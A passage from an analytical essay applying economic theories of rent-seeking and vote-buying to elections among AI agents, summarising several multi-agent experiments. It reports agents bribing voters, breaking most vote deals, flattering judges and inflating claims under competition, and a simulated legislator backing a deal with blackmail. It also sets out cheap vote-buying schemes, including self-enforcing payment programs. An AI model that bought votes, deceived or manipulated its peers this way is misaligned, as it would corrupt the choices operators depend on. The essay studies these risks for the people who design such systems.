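If each of the five candidates gives its 4 tokens to voters instead of spending them on drafts, all 20 tokens still exist. These bribes are transfers, so strictly speaking they waste nothing.

The usual reply is that bribes make the office that receives them worth competing for. Suppose each term's manager pays the reviewer 10 tokens to pass its work. The reviewer's post is then worth 10 tokens more per term, and by the formula five agents competing for it would spend another 8 in total. If they compete by bribing another agent, that agent's position becomes more valuable in turn. The waste occurs wherever agents use real resources, rather than bribes, to win a position that attracts bribes.

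Bribes lead to wasteful spending only if agents can compete for the position that receives them. Every agent in the Hierarchical Game automatically has a vote, so none can spend anything to become a voter, and a bribe to a voter just moves resources from one agent to another. This would not hold if agents could earn votes or create copies of themselves to cast them.

Bribes among people also often seem smaller than the theory predicts. Tullock was puzzled that favours seem to sell for a tiny fraction of their worth, perhaps ten million dollars for a policy worth a billion. One explanation is distrust, since neither side can sue over a broken bargain. Agents in the Hierarchical Game broke most of their deals too, so a sensible candidate would pay little for a promised vote.

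### What agents spend when messages are free

Much of the competition inside firms consists of trying to persuade the boss rather than bribe them. The economist Paul Milgrom called this *influence activity* in a 1988 paper and in another with John Roberts. An employee who hopes for promotion can spend an hour working or an hour persuading the boss. Persuasion takes an hour away from work, and it gives the boss worse information because employees choose what to report and how to present it. The boss can't just stop listening, since the same employees know things the boss needs to know. Some firms therefore decide certain matters by a fixed rule such as seniority, and accept that the rule will sometimes pick the wrong person.

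AI agents can produce persuasive messages with almost no effort, but somebody has to pay for the computation. If five agents each send one public message a round and the other four must each process it, the group processes 20 messages a round. With fifty agents, it processes 2,450. In Tullock's model, candidates spend their own money, so none would knowingly spend more than the office is worth, but an agent whose operator pays for the computation doesn't have that reason to stop.

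When persuasion takes little effort, information also becomes less reliable. *The Wealth of Agents* (Hanjie, Jimenez and colleagues, 2026) simulated many developers whose agents compete for work. A router, which is an allocator in the sense used here, chose among the agents partly by reading descriptions that a model wrote to highlight each agent's strengths. The descriptions were often too positive. Hanjie and colleagues chose this setup to represent developers' interest in attracting work, so the agents did not learn to exaggerate on their own. Because the researchers didn't expect the descriptions to be reliable, they also had the router learn from results. It recorded each answer next to the correct one and ranked the agents overall and by type of task. An operator choosing a manager seldom has correct answers to compare against.

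The largest cost may come from appointing the wrong agent. In the Hierarchical Game, Claude workers contributed about half as much under a Qwen manager as under a Grok manager. With four such workers, the difference would cost the group about 24 tokens a round, or 119 over a five-round term, nearly five times the salary. The estimate rests on very few games, but it suggests that a campaign that cost nothing and put the worse manager in office could do more damage than one that used up the entire rent.

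### The Hunger Game Debate

*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested how competition affects the work itself. Four language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) discussed a task over several rounds. In each round, all four wrote a proposal at the same time after seeing all the earlier rounds. In the competitive version, the researchers told the agents in the prompt that the discussion was a zero-sum game with one winner, that the loser would be "removed from the platform", and that completing the task was their first priority.

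The tasks were finding hard-to-locate facts, writing a research proposal and writing a persuasive essay. A language model rated every proposal from 0 to 4 on flattery, inflammatory tone, aggressiveness and *puffery* (inflated claims about one's own work). The over-competition score is the average of the four ratings. Quality is the share of correct answers on the fact-finding task and a factual accuracy score on the other two.

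| Task | Measure | Ordinary debate | Competitive debate | Competitive debate with fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts | Quality | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| | Over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Research proposal | Quality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| | Over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essay | Quality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| | Over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

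Competition did the most harm in tasks with no single correct answer. Factual accuracy fell by about half in the essays and by almost two thirds in the research proposals, but only slightly in fact-finding. In the essay task, the proposals also drifted off topic in 81 percent of cases, up from 15 percent. This matters for contests over a manager's post because managing well is more like writing a persuasive essay than answering a question with one correct answer.

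The fair judge commented on every proposal after each round, using criteria such as completeness and feasibility. Agents boasted and attacked one another less, and the essays and research proposals became more accurate, though still worse than in the ordinary debate. But in fact-finding, the share of correct answers halved. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge made the agents converge and discouraged the speculation that a hard search needs. The judge's instructions may have contributed, because it had to rate how likely an answer was to be right and how confident it sounded, apparently without a correct answer for comparison. An operator who added such a judge could see a much more civil discussion and not notice that the fact-finding answers had got worse.

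A judge instructed to praise one favoured agent whatever it wrote produced something close to influence activity. Flattery increased, especially from Gemini, Grok and Claude, and puffery rose slightly for o3 and Grok, although the agents became less aggressive. The flattery was wasted effort because the judge's preference was fixed in advance.

In another version, the agents themselves voted on which proposal was worst, and the loser was eliminated. That also reduced over-competition, but the voting became more tactical as the group shrank. In the essay task, the rating for voting against a rival to protect oneself rose from 0.08 in the first round to 0.42 in the third, on the same 0-to-4 scale.

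None of these agents was competing for an office or a salary, and the threat of removal is a much harsher incentive than 5 extra tokens a round. The prompt also said that an agent could win only if an evaluator adopted its proposal, which practically invites self-promotion. So the experiment is better evidence of what open competition can do to agents' work than of how much they would spend on an ordinary promotion. However, ChatGPT-4o was among the least competitive in a larger group of ten models, which fits the salary experiment, where GPT-4o made no offers.

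### Do extra copies help?

A person can enter a contest only once, but anyone who runs an AI agent can usually run several. Whether running several helps depends on how each entrant's spending affects its chance of winning.

Splitting into several copies makes no difference in Tullock's raffle, because two copies that spend 2 tokens each hold the same number of tickets as one agent that spends 4. Garimidi, Neuder and Roughgarden (2026) prove this in *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* for a version of the contest in which suppliers compete for paid computing work. They call such a rule *Sybil-proof*, meaning that nobody gains by posing as several participants. They also describe a rule that isn't Sybil-proof, which gives every bidder a share of the work and gives larger shares to lower bids. Under that rule, a supplier can keep adding identical bids and collect another share for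 each.

The same reasoning applies to the other contests. If $r$ is one half, each of five rivals spending 4 tokens has a 20 percent chance of winning. A rival that splits its 4 tokens between two copies raises its chance to 26 percent, because small amounts count for relatively more. If $r$ is 2, splitting cuts the chance to 11 percent. Copies are useless in an all-pay auction, where only the largest single amount counts. They are most useful when every candidate gets something for free. If each candidate is limited to four drafts, an agent with two copies can write eight and submit the best. If the operator draws the manager's name at random from five candidates, an agent that enters three more copies of itself raises its chance from 20 to 50 percent.

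All this assumes that the copies share a goal. The five Claude agents in a single-model group did not, so they count as five rivals. Copies that do share a goal help each other more in an election by voting than by standing. If three of seven agents are copies, they may split their own support if all three stand, whereas a single candidate starts with three votes and needs only one more for a majority.

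## When does a promised favour win a vote?

A candidate that is one vote short can offer a favour in exchange for that vote. This works only if the voter values the favour more than its own choice of candidate and believes that the favour will come. Political scientists and economists have worked out when this happens among people, mostly with formal models. For AI agents, the nearest evidence comes from the Hierarchical Game, which wasn't designed to test those models.

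### Would the reward survive a different vote?

In *Brokers, Voters, and Clientelism*, Stokes, Dunning and colleagues (2012) call a promise programmatic if the rules for handing out the benefit are public and actually decide who gets it. Any other offer is clientelism if a person's benefit depends on that person's vote, and only favouritism if it doesn't, as when a manager rewards agents of its own model family however they vote.

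Progresa, a Mexican anti-poverty programme, passes both parts of the test for a programmatic promise. It pays 2.5 million families under published rules about income, school attendance and medical checkups, and audits show that the recipients closely match those rules. An emergency food programme in Argentina also had formal rules, but local politicians changed the lists of recipients to win votes. The political scientist Weitz-Shapiro found such interference in 85 of the 127 municipalities she studied.

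A single message from an agent can be checked more quickly. The offer is clientelist if a recipient who votes for someone else would lose the benefit even when the sender wins. By this test, "One reward token a round if you vote for me" is clientelist, but a promise to reward the two highest contributors is not. The United States Supreme Court made a similar distinction in 1982, when it held that a candidate's promise was not vote-buying because he had made it openly and it extended to all citizens, including those who voted against him.

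Some messages in the Hierarchical Game are harder to classify. Seyedin and colleagues count one from a Qwen agent as coalition-building: "If elected, I'll verify contributions via public ledger and reward consistent cooperators." Taken literally, this is a programmatic promise, since the reward depends on contributions that everyone could check on a public ledger. But the agent sent the message privately, so it could have promised another voter something different.

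An operator can learn more from what the manager does after the election. If two agents contribute the same amount but only the one that voted for the manager gets a reward, the manager isn't following the public rule.

### What an office costs

If all five agents in the Hierarchical Game vote for themselves, the result is a five-way tie, which the game breaks at random. But if agent A persuades agent B to vote for A, A wins 2-1-1-1 with only one vote besides its own. With a manager's salary of 5 tokens a round, A can pay B one reward token each round, which adds 3 tokens to B's earnings, and keep the other 4.

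B should accept, because voting for itself would give it a one-in-five chance of earning 5 tokens a round, or an average of 1 token a round.

If the rules require a majority, A needs two clients and keeps 3 tokens. It could buy all four other votes and still keep 1. Majority rule offers more protection in larger groups. In a group of eleven, A would need five clients, which would use up its whole salary. Under plurality rule, one client would still be enough if everyone else voted for themselves.

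One client is enough for A only while the other agents split their votes. If C, D and E agree on a candidate, they beat A and B by three votes to two, so A needs a second client even under plurality rule.

C could also try to outbid A by offering B two reward tokens a round. The game triples every reward token, so B would earn 6 tokens while C kept 3, and C would do better to sell its own vote than to buy B's. Manager and client earn the same, 3.75 tokens, when the manager gives up 1.25, so candidates have little reason to bid more than that.

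These prices apply only if the voters don't care who manages them. If B expected to lose 4 tokens a round because A managed badly, one reward token would not be enough to win B's vote.

### Paying only for the decisive vote

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that an outsider can bribe a committee into approving a proposal at almost no cost, even if all its members strongly oppose it.

Suppose three agents vote by majority on whether to make a poor manager permanent, and each of them would lose 10 tokens if the proposal passed. With ordinary bribes, the buyer would have to compensate two of them in full, at a cost of about 20 tokens. Instead, it promises each voter one hundredth of a token for voting yes, plus another 10 tokens if that vote turns out to be decisive. Each voter then faces these results:

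| How the other two vote | Result of voting no | Result of voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | 0 | 0.01 |
| One yes, one no | 0 | 0.01 |
| Both yes | −10 | −9.99 |

In every row, a voter ends up 0.01 tokens better off by voting yes than by voting no, so all three vote yes. No single vote is then decisive, and the buyer pays 0.03 tokens for a decision that costs the voters 30.

Talking it over doesn't help the voters, because each still gains by voting yes whatever the others have said. They would need a binding agreement, such as a fine for anyone who votes yes. Dal Bó suggests that political parties may help legislators enforce such agreements. He also offers the result as an explanation for Tullock's puzzle of why favours are so cheap to buy, and cites American data in which interest groups received benefits worth roughly 10,000 times what they spent.

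The scheme fails if the proposal needs a unanimous vote, because every yes is then decisive and the buyer has to pay about 30 tokens. The scheme also costs more if voting the wrong way hurts the voter, as when constituents punish a legislator for a bad vote that didn't change the outcome. If each agent lost 4 tokens merely for voting yes, the buyer would have to pay about 12. If the buyer can't see how each agent voted, it can't single out the decisive votes, so the price returns to about 20.

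The voters must also trust the buyer to pay. If exactly two vote yes, both votes are decisive and the buyer owes just over 20 tokens. Dal Bó assumes the buyer would pay, because a buyer that deals with many committees has a reputation to protect. A manager in the Hierarchical Game could back such a promise, since its reward budget can add as much as 30 tokens a round to other agents' earnings. But elections in that game have several candidates, while the three rows of the table cover a yes-or-no vote.

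### When a rival can bid last

Dal Bó's vote buyer has no rival. In *Buying Supermajorities*, Groseclose and Snyder (1996) consider a buyer that must make its offers first, before a rival can buy some of the votes back. They find that the first buyer often does best to buy more votes than it needs.

For example, if five voters don't care who wins and a rival will spend up to 12 tokens, buying a bare majority costs more than buying four or five votes. If the first buyer pays for three votes, the rival needs to win back only one, so the buyer must pay slightly more than 12 tokens for each, or about 36 in total. If the buyer pays for four, the rival must win back two, so about 6 tokens each is enough, or 24 in total. If the buyer pays for all five, the rival must win back three, so about 4 tokens each is enough, or 20 in total.

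Buying extra votes is less worthwhile when the voters prefer the rival, because the buyer must overcome that preference for each additional voter. *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* (Fehrler and Schneider, 2019) gives an example with three voters and a rival that will spend up to 2. If the voters barely lean towards the rival, buying all three costs 5, while buying two costs 6. If they favour the rival by 4.5 each, the cheapest option is to buy only two, at 7 each.

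Fehrler and Schneider also had students play the buyers, with seven voters in most rounds. The students did buy more than bare majorities, and they bought fewer votes when the voters leaned more strongly towards the rival. But the amounts often differed from the predictions, and when winning was expensive but still profitable, about a third of the first buyers offered nothing. A computer played the voters and always took the better offer, so the experiment tested how people buy votes but not whether voters stick to a bargain. Groseclose and Snyder (2000) acknowledged an error in one of their propositions but maintained that bare majorities should be rare.

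Bought votes can therefore produce a landslide whether or not the buyer has a rival, so a large majority isn't proof of honest support. The incumbents in the Hierarchical Game don't fit either model. They typically won because the other votes were scattered.

The timing of the payment also affects its size. Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky (2008), in *Vote Buying*, compare two parties that pay for votes in advance with two that promise to pay only if they win. Voters tend to receive much more from the promises. A losing party owes nothing, so it can raise its promises to the full value it places on winning, and the winner has to match them.

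### Why should anyone keep the bargain?

These calculations assume that buyers pay what they promised, but in a single election they have no reason to. Once B has voted and A is manager, A keeps 4 tokens a round if it pays B and 5 if it doesn't. B can work this out beforehand, so the promise shouldn't win its vote. If A pays before the election, B can take the tokens and vote for itself.

*Perverse Accountability* (Stokes 2005) treats vote-buying as a prisoner's dilemma. The party and the voter both gain from the deal, but each gains more by taking what the other gives and giving nothing back.

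Paying in advance removes the risk that the buyer won't pay, though the voter could still take the payment and not vote as agreed. Chen (2019) models a leader who approaches the members of a group one after another, and finds that advance payments let the leader pass policies that promises could not. The leader fully compensates the members whose votes are indispensable and pays the others almost nothing. In the Hierarchical Game, only the sitting manager can hand out tokens, so an incumbent can pay in advance while a challenger can only promise. This would give incumbents an advantage even if they managed badly.

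### What repeated elections change

A and B have more reason to be honest if they expect to deal with each other again. Suppose A earns 20 tokens a term by paying B and 25 by cheating. If A cheats, B votes for itself at the next election, the five-way tie returns, and A can expect only 5 tokens a term from then on. Let $\delta$ be the chance that each term is followed by another election. A does at least as well by paying if

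$$\frac{20}{1-\delta} \ge 25 + \frac{5\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad \delta \ge \frac14.$$

So a one-in-four chance of another election is enough to make A keep its promise, provided nobody else will deal with A after it cheats B.

Stokes works out the voter's side. In her model, a party pays a voter at each election and stops for good if it catches the voter breaking the deal. Let $b$ be the benefit, $c$ what the voter gives up by voting against its own preference, $p$ the chance that the party notices a broken deal, and $\beta$ the weight the voter puts on the next election compared with this one. A voter that keeps the deal gains $b-c$ each time. A voter that breaks it gains $b$ now, but keeps the arrangement only if the party doesn't notice. Keeping the deal is at least as good if

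$$\frac{b-c}{1-\beta} \ge b + \beta(1-p)\,\frac{b-c}{1-\beta}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad c \le \frac{p\beta}{1-\beta+p\beta}\,b.$$

B receives 15 tokens a term. The table shows the most that B would give up per term to keep receiving them.

| Chance that A notices a broken deal | Patient voter ($\beta = 0.9$) | Impatient voter ($\beta = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13.5 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 12.3 | 5.0 |
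| 10% | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

Patience can make up for a lot of poor monitoring. If A would catch a patient voter only one time in ten, that voter still gives up nearly as much as an impatient one that A would always catch.

The model also predicts that a party will reward voters who mildly prefer the other side. The party gains nothing by rewarding voters who would support it anyway, and winning over strong opponents would take a larger reward than it can offer.

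Stokes tested her theory in Argentina, where ballots are secret but parties have members in most neighbourhoods. In a 2003 survey, 37 percent of respondents believed party workers could find out how a neighbour had voted. A Peronist party organiser was asked how she treated someone she suspected of taking favours and voting for someone else. She answered, "He's dead. He died, forever." In an earlier survey, 12 percent of low-income respondents had received goods such as food or mattresses during the last campaign. People in smaller towns, where neighbours know more about one another, were more likely to have received something, which fits the idea that vote-buying depends on monitoring.

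*Vote Buying or Turnout Buying?* (Nichter, 2008) offers another explanation for the same data. A party can pay its supporters to vote, and then it needs to check only that they did. If so, the rewards should go to strong supporters instead of mild opponents, and Nichter finds that the Argentine survey fits this better. Every agent in the Hierarchical Game votes, so a buyer can't increase turnout. But in a system where agents may abstain, a buyer could use a record of who voted, even if it didn't show how they voted.

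### The last election

If the agents know that the fourth election is the last, A will stop paying B after it because there are no more votes to win. B expects this, so a promise can't win its vote in the fourth election. A then gains nothing by paying B during the third term, so B should ignore A's promise in the third election too. The same reasoning applies to the second and first elections, so A's promises can't win B's vote in any of the four.

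Repeated elections can sustain a deal only if neither side knows which election will be the last. Stokes thinks this condition held for Argentina's long-established parties. She contrasts them with a party that opened a soup kitchen in a poor neighbourhood of Lima shortly before Peru's 1985 election. The residents correctly predicted that it would close after election day, and they were unmoved by the party's appeal for votes.

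If an operator sets up a group of agents for one job and then shuts it down, there will be a last election, but this discourages deals only if the agents know about it. Those in the Hierarchical Game may not have known. The shortened prompt that Seyedin and colleagues publish mentions a vote every five rounds but not that the game ends after twenty. When Grok and Qwen were both in a mixed group without a manager, their contributions fell towards zero by the final round. They may have seen the end coming, or this may have been the gradual decline common in public goods games.

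### What agents remember and what they can see

An agent can punish another for breaking a deal only if it remembers the deal. Agents in the Hierarchical Game received its full history, including private messages addressed to them. Seyedin and colleagues don't say whether this history also included the private messages an agent had sent. If it didn't, a newly elected manager might have had no record of its own promises. This could help explain, along with opportunism, why both sides honoured only 18 percent of the traced deals.

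The deals were also private, so only the cheated voter knew that a promise had been broken. A could promise a reward to B before the first election, C before the second, D before the third and E before the fourth, and pay none of them. It would collect 100 tokens of salary over the game, compared with 80 for a manager that paid one client throughout. If B could warn the others, the trick would work only once.

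However, a reputation system can work against the operator. A manager known to reward its supporters can win votes with promises more easily than one known to cheat them, so the system may make clientelism more reliable. It would be safer to record how well managers do the job than how faithfully they reward their supporters.

Buyers also need to find out how their clients voted. Party officials standing near New Jersey's early automatic voting machines, introduced in 1890, could tell from the clicks which candidate a voter had picked. Secret ballots hide less in a small group than in a large one, and with five agents the published totals can reveal almost as much as the clicks did. If A paid only B and then received only its own vote, B broke the deal. If A paid two agents and one vote is missing, A knows that one of them cheated but not which.

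### Do agents behave like the voters in these models?

Voters in most of these models care only about what they gain and lose. Agents in the Hierarchical Game had instructions to maximise their own earnings, so the assumption is reasonable there. An agent without such instructions might refuse a bribe that a voter in these models would take.

People sometimes return favours even when they have nothing to gain. Finan and Schechter (2011), in *Vote-Buying and Reciprocity*, argue that accepting money makes people feel obliged to return the favour, which can sustain vote-buying even if nobody can enforce the deal. They combined survey data with an experiment that measured how readily people repaid kindness, and found that politicians targeted the people who repaid it most. A language model trained on human writing and rewarded for being helpful might also return favours this way. If so, a known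 last election would offer less protection against vote-buying than the theory suggests.

Agents also may not look far ahead. Voters in the Hierarchical Game often voted for managers that then paid nothing. They may have hoped for rewards in later terms, or they may not have considered why the manager would pay. Dal Bó's offer requires a different kind of reasoning, because a voter has to go through all three rows of the table to see why it should accept. A model that noticed only the hundredth of a token might turn the offer down, and be better off if the others did the same.

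Finally, an agent needs something to offer for a vote. A manager in the Hierarchical Game has a budget for rewards, but many deployed agents have no money to transfer and could offer only easier assignments or a lenient review. Other agents may not value these, or may doubt that they will receive them. Agents that control money and can write software might remove the need for trust with a program that releases the payment as soon as the promised vote appears in the record. Neither side could then cheat, so a deal could hold even in the last election.

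## Do elections among AI agents produce good leaders?

An agent that cares who governs it is harder to bribe, but this protects the operator only if agents can tell good candidates from bad ones. Experiments have produced mixed evidence on whether they can. In a simulated fishing village, agents usually voted for candidates that protected the lake. In a game with nothing to gain or lose, they supported agents that shared their label, even when the label was an arbitrary colour. None of these offices paid a salary, so the studies are better evidence about agents' judgement than about bribery.

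### A fishing village holds elections

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) gave eight agents a shared lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent decides privately how much to catch. The remaining fish then multiply by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons. The game lasts six months but ends early if fewer than 5 tons are left. On average, each agent can take about 6 tons a month without shrinking the stock.

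Four of the eight agents are candidates for leader, and each has a personality assigned in its prompt. A *competitive* agent wants to do better than the others, an *individualistic* one cares only about its own catch, a *prosocial* one wants everyone to do well, and an *altruistic* one will sacrifice its own catch for the group. The voters don't see these descriptions. Every month the candidates publish their agendas, the other four agents vote, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Only the leader sees how much everyone caught. It reports the figures to the group, truthfully or not, and opens a discussion, but it can't punish anyone.

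Prosocial and altruistic candidates won most of the votes, and competitive ones often got none. GPT-4.1 voters favoured prosocial candidates from the early months, when they had little besides the candidates' agendas to judge by. Gemini 2.5 Flash voters were less consistent and sometimes gave individualistic candidates strong support, particularly when the prompt allowed agents to conceal their reasoning and manipulate information.

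Faulkner and colleagues report that groups with elected leaders caught 55.4 percent more fish than leaderless groups and lasted 128.6 percent longer, but their tables imply smaller gains. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in groups of eight, and GPT-4.1 also in groups of twenty, each with an honest and a deceptive prompt. Averaged over these eight settings, which had equal numbers of runs, groups with elected leaders caught 43 percent more fish and lasted 58 percent longer. It is unclear how the researchers calculated the higher figures.

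The benefit of electing leaders also depended on the model. With the deceptive prompt, GPT-4.1 groups of eight caught 133 tons with elected leaders and 127 without, and survived about equally long either way. With the honest prompt, leaderless Gemini groups lasted almost the full six months but caught only 114 tons, compared with 213 under elected leaders. Those groups apparently needed a leader to get them to fish more.

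### Would an appointed leader have done as well?

Some groups had a permanent leader instead of elections. These are the results for GPT-4o with the honest prompt:

| Leader | Total catch (tons) | Months survived, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 |
| Elected | 179 | 4.5 |
| Permanent, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 |
| Permanent, altruistic | 182 | 5.2 |
| Permanent, individualistic | 165 | 3.2 |
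| Permanent, competitive | 101 | 1.1 |

Elected leaders did better than the average permanent leader but worse than permanent prosocial leaders. Groups with a permanent prosocial leader lasted longer than groups with elections in all eight settings and caught more fish in seven. The average for permanent leaders is low largely because groups under a competitive leader emptied the lake almost immediately. Without those groups, the advantage of elections in total catch shrinks from 14 to 3 percent.

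An operator that knows which agent would lead well can therefore appoint it. Elections are more useful to an operator that doesn't know, because voters can avoid or remove a bad leader. In the Hierarchical Game, too, Seyedin and colleagues rank permanent managers above elected ones, and elected managers above rotating ones, at getting agents to cooperate.

It is also unclear how much of the gain over leaderless groups came from the elections. Groups with elections included four candidates with assigned personalities, all of whom fished, while leaderless groups had no such agents. An altruistic candidate catches little and so helps preserve the lake whether or not it wins. A comparison group with the same four candidates but a leader chosen by lot would have separated the effect of voting from the effect of the candidates' presence.

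The candidates' leanings could matter a great deal. Among GPT-4.1 groups of eight given the honest prompt, those whose candidates leaned altruistic always survived to the end but caught only 122 tons, compared with 218 tons for groups whose candidates leaned competitive.

### Kind leaders can be wrong for the job

The kind of leader that voters preferred in the fishing village did badly in a different simulation. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025) had agents run a colony on Mars, where each agent had to balance its own goals against contributing to the colony's upkeep. The researchers appointed one agent as leader and varied how much it cared about others, measured as an angle, with higher angles meaning more concern. Colonies survived less often as the angle rose, and did worst under leaders at 30 and 60 degrees,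 whom Faulkner and colleagues would classify as prosocial and altruistic.

Faulkner and colleagues cite the suggestion that selfish leaders are better at coercing others to pay. But the pattern also appeared when the other players knew who the leader was and nobody had told the leader. A leader deliberately using its position does not easily explain that result.

The task may explain the difference. Protecting a lake requires restraint, which a considerate leader can practise and encourage, while sustaining the colony requires its members to give something up. If so, agents that always vote for the most considerate candidate will choose well for some jobs and badly for others.

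### Better rules for the winners

A leader's conduct also depends on the rules it works under. In *Democracy-in-Silico*, Srinivasan and Patapati (2025) simulated a small state with ten citizens, four legislators, a prime minister, a media agent and a mediator. Each agent played a character with past traumas and a hidden agenda. Over ten sessions, the state faced a budget crisis and a water shortage.

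The researchers could vary three things. Elections used either plurality rule or proportional representation, which gives parties seats in proportion to their votes. The constitution was either a minimal charter with weakly enforced rules or a stronger one that required public votes and protected the opposition. Debate was either free or led by the mediator, which looked for compromises.

To measure abuse of power, Srinivasan and Patapati built a Power-Preservation Index. A program searches speeches, bills and media reports for self-serving language in eight categories, such as suppressing the opposition or bypassing the legislature. It rates each instance as low, medium or high in severity and adds up the instances, weighted by severity. The index averaged 1.85 with the minimal charter and free debate, 0.92 with the stronger charter and free debate, and 0.45 with the stronger charter and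 the mediator. Across the same three setups, the number of policies enacted rose from two to six to nine.

Under the weakest rules, one legislator offered a colleague a trade: "Support my Accountability Act, and I deliver the Progressive Caucus for your pet projects." The legislator backed this logrolling with a threat of blackmail. But the characters' assigned beliefs included "Power is the only currency that matters", so the agents were partly playing the roles they had been given.

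The index also measures what agents say, and the stronger charter put instructions in the legislators' prompts not to manipulate procedure in favour of incumbents. That charter could have made them more polite without making them more honest. All three reported combinations used plurality rule, so the results don't show whether proportional representation would have helped. They also show little about voters' judgement, because the second of the two scheduled elections fell in the final session. Srinivasan and Patapati report averages over several runs, but the settings in their appendix list only one run per combination.

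### Voting for one's own label

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) studied elections in which agents had almost no reason to prefer one candidate to another. No agent received a personality or a reward. Groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents, drawn from three to five families of open models, had to choose a leader to speak for them to humans. In each round, every agent cast a vote, possibly for itself, and sent a private message to two others. A candidate needed three quarters of the votes to win, and the group failed if nobody had won after 20 rounds.

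In some groups, agents saw only one another's numbers, while in others they also saw each agent's model family. Del Giudice and colleagues looked for clusters of agents that adopted one another's votes and scored how closely the clusters matched the families, where a score near zero means no relation and one means a perfect match. The scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.08 without family labels and from 0.24 to 0.53 with them.

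To test whether the agents were recognising models that wrote like themselves, the researchers shuffled the labels, so that a Qwen model might be told it was a Gemma model. The voting blocs followed the false labels much more closely than the true families. Blocs also formed around labels such as "teal" and "coral", which rules out company reputation as the cause. This is the clearest causal result in any of these studies, because only the label changed.

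The blocs made it harder to agree. The tokens in this table are the pieces of text that the models generated:

| Agents | Labels shown? | Elected a leader | Rounds used | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | No | 100% | 6.9 | 91,000 |
| 9 | Yes | 96% | 9.8 | 161,000 |
| 12 | No | 99% | 7.2 | 114,000 |
| 12 | Yes | 86% | 10.5 | 208,000 |
| 25 | No | 99% | 7.9 | 216,000 |
| 25 | Yes | 84% | 10.9 | 403,000 |

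A winner needed seven votes, so in a group of nine with three agents from each family, any family that voted together could block every outside candidate. Nearly all groups of nine still elected someone, so families usually did not keep voting together against outsiders.

In another version, each group faced a difficult science question and the elected agent's answer counted for everyone. Labels reduced the share of correct answers from 81.8 to 75.0 percent with nine agents, and from 72.2 to 64.1 percent with twelve. Groups that elected nobody counted as wrong, so the drop includes both poor choices of leader and failures to elect one.

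Labels made no difference in the Hierarchical Game, but each of the five agents in its mixed groups came from a different family, so none could form a bloc with another agent from its own family.

Labels may also make vote-buying cheaper. A candidate that can count on its own family's support needs to buy fewer votes, and under plurality rule it may not need to buy any.

### The AI Village elects DeepSeek

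The AI Village is a long-running project in which agents from several companies, each with its own computer, share a group chat and pursue goals together. On day 279 of the project, the organisers asked the agents to elect a leader to choose the week's goal. The account in AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week’s goal!* comes from a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which comes with a warning that it may contain errors.

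GPT-5 prepared an online ballot, but nobody published it, and the agents voted in the chat instead. They used approval voting, which let each voter support several candidates. DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro tied with 9 approvals each. DeepSeek then won a runoff by 7 votes to 1 to 0. Nine agents voted in a later election. If about as many voted in the approval round, almost all of them approved of all three candidates, and the result showed very little about their preferences.

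DeepSeek chose to build an interactive fiction game, which took three days and four rounds of fixes to get working. The agents then re-elected it by 9 votes to 0, and its opponent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also voted for it. At the end of the day, its second project, a knowledge base, was still only on DeepSeek's computer. DeepSeek could work only with text, so it couldn't upload the file to Google Drive, and the file was too long to post in the chat.

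The unanimous vote may have been a fair judgement that DeepSeek had led well under difficult conditions, but it may also reflect a habit of going along with the group. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes how agents in the Village praise one another's ideas extravagantly and treat agreement as evidence, though she stresses that the Village is not a controlled experiment.

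The organisers later asked newer agents to train their own leader. According to AI Village's *AIs finetune their own leader*, the agents started with a model too small to find its way around the Village, and the organisers then suggested using the most capable one available.

### Why do the results differ?

The elections differ in many ways at once:

| Setting | Does the office pay? | Private messages? | Do candidates have a record? | Voting rule |
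|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Game | In some games | Yes | Mainly the manager | Plurality, self-votes allowed |
| Fishing village | No | No | Yes, after the first month | Plurality, candidates don't vote |
| Democracy-in-Silico | No | None described | From earlier sessions | Plurality in the reported runs |
| Label experiment | No | Yes | No | Three quarters of votes, self-votes allowed |
| AI Village | No | Possible by email | From earlier projects | Approval, then a runoff |

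Perhaps agents rely on labels when they know nothing else about the candidates. The science questions partly test this, because agents could compare one another's answers. The match between blocs and labels fell from 0.43–0.53 to 0.28–0.40 with nine agents, but didn't fall with twelve. Relevant information about candidates may therefore weaken bloc voting, but it doesn't reliably prevent it.

Voters in the fishing village also had a real choice because the candidates' prompts gave them different aims, while voters in single-model groups of the Hierarchical Game chose among copies of the same model. But managers in the Hierarchical Game kept their positions almost as firmly in mixed groups, so variety among candidates isn't enough to unseat a manager. The fishing village also had the advantage that candidates couldn't split the opposition by voting for themselves. Nobody has tried the Hierarchical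 Game with that restriction.

It is still unknown whether a salary leads agents to elect worse leaders. Only the Hierarchical Game varied the salary, and all the agents in each of its groups ran on the same model, so voters could not choose a better or worse one.

The effect of private messages is equally uncertain, as none of these studies held the same election with and without them. Seyedin and colleagues varied how agents could communicate, but only in groups that had no manager. Cooperation averaged 92 percent when agents could send public messages and 70 percent when they could send only private ones. Gemini agents cooperated less with private messages alone (31.5 percent) than with no communication (55.5 percent). Private messages can evidently reduce cooperation even when there is no office to compete for, but this doesn't show that they help bad candidates win.

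The AI Village is the only case in which the same agents judged the same candidates under two voting rules. Approval voting produced a tie, and the runoff that followed produced a landslide. A runoff forces voters to choose one candidate, which could account for the whole change. But if the agents also cast their runoff votes in the open chat, later voters could have followed earlier ones.

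## Do agents trade favours or abuse office without being paid to?

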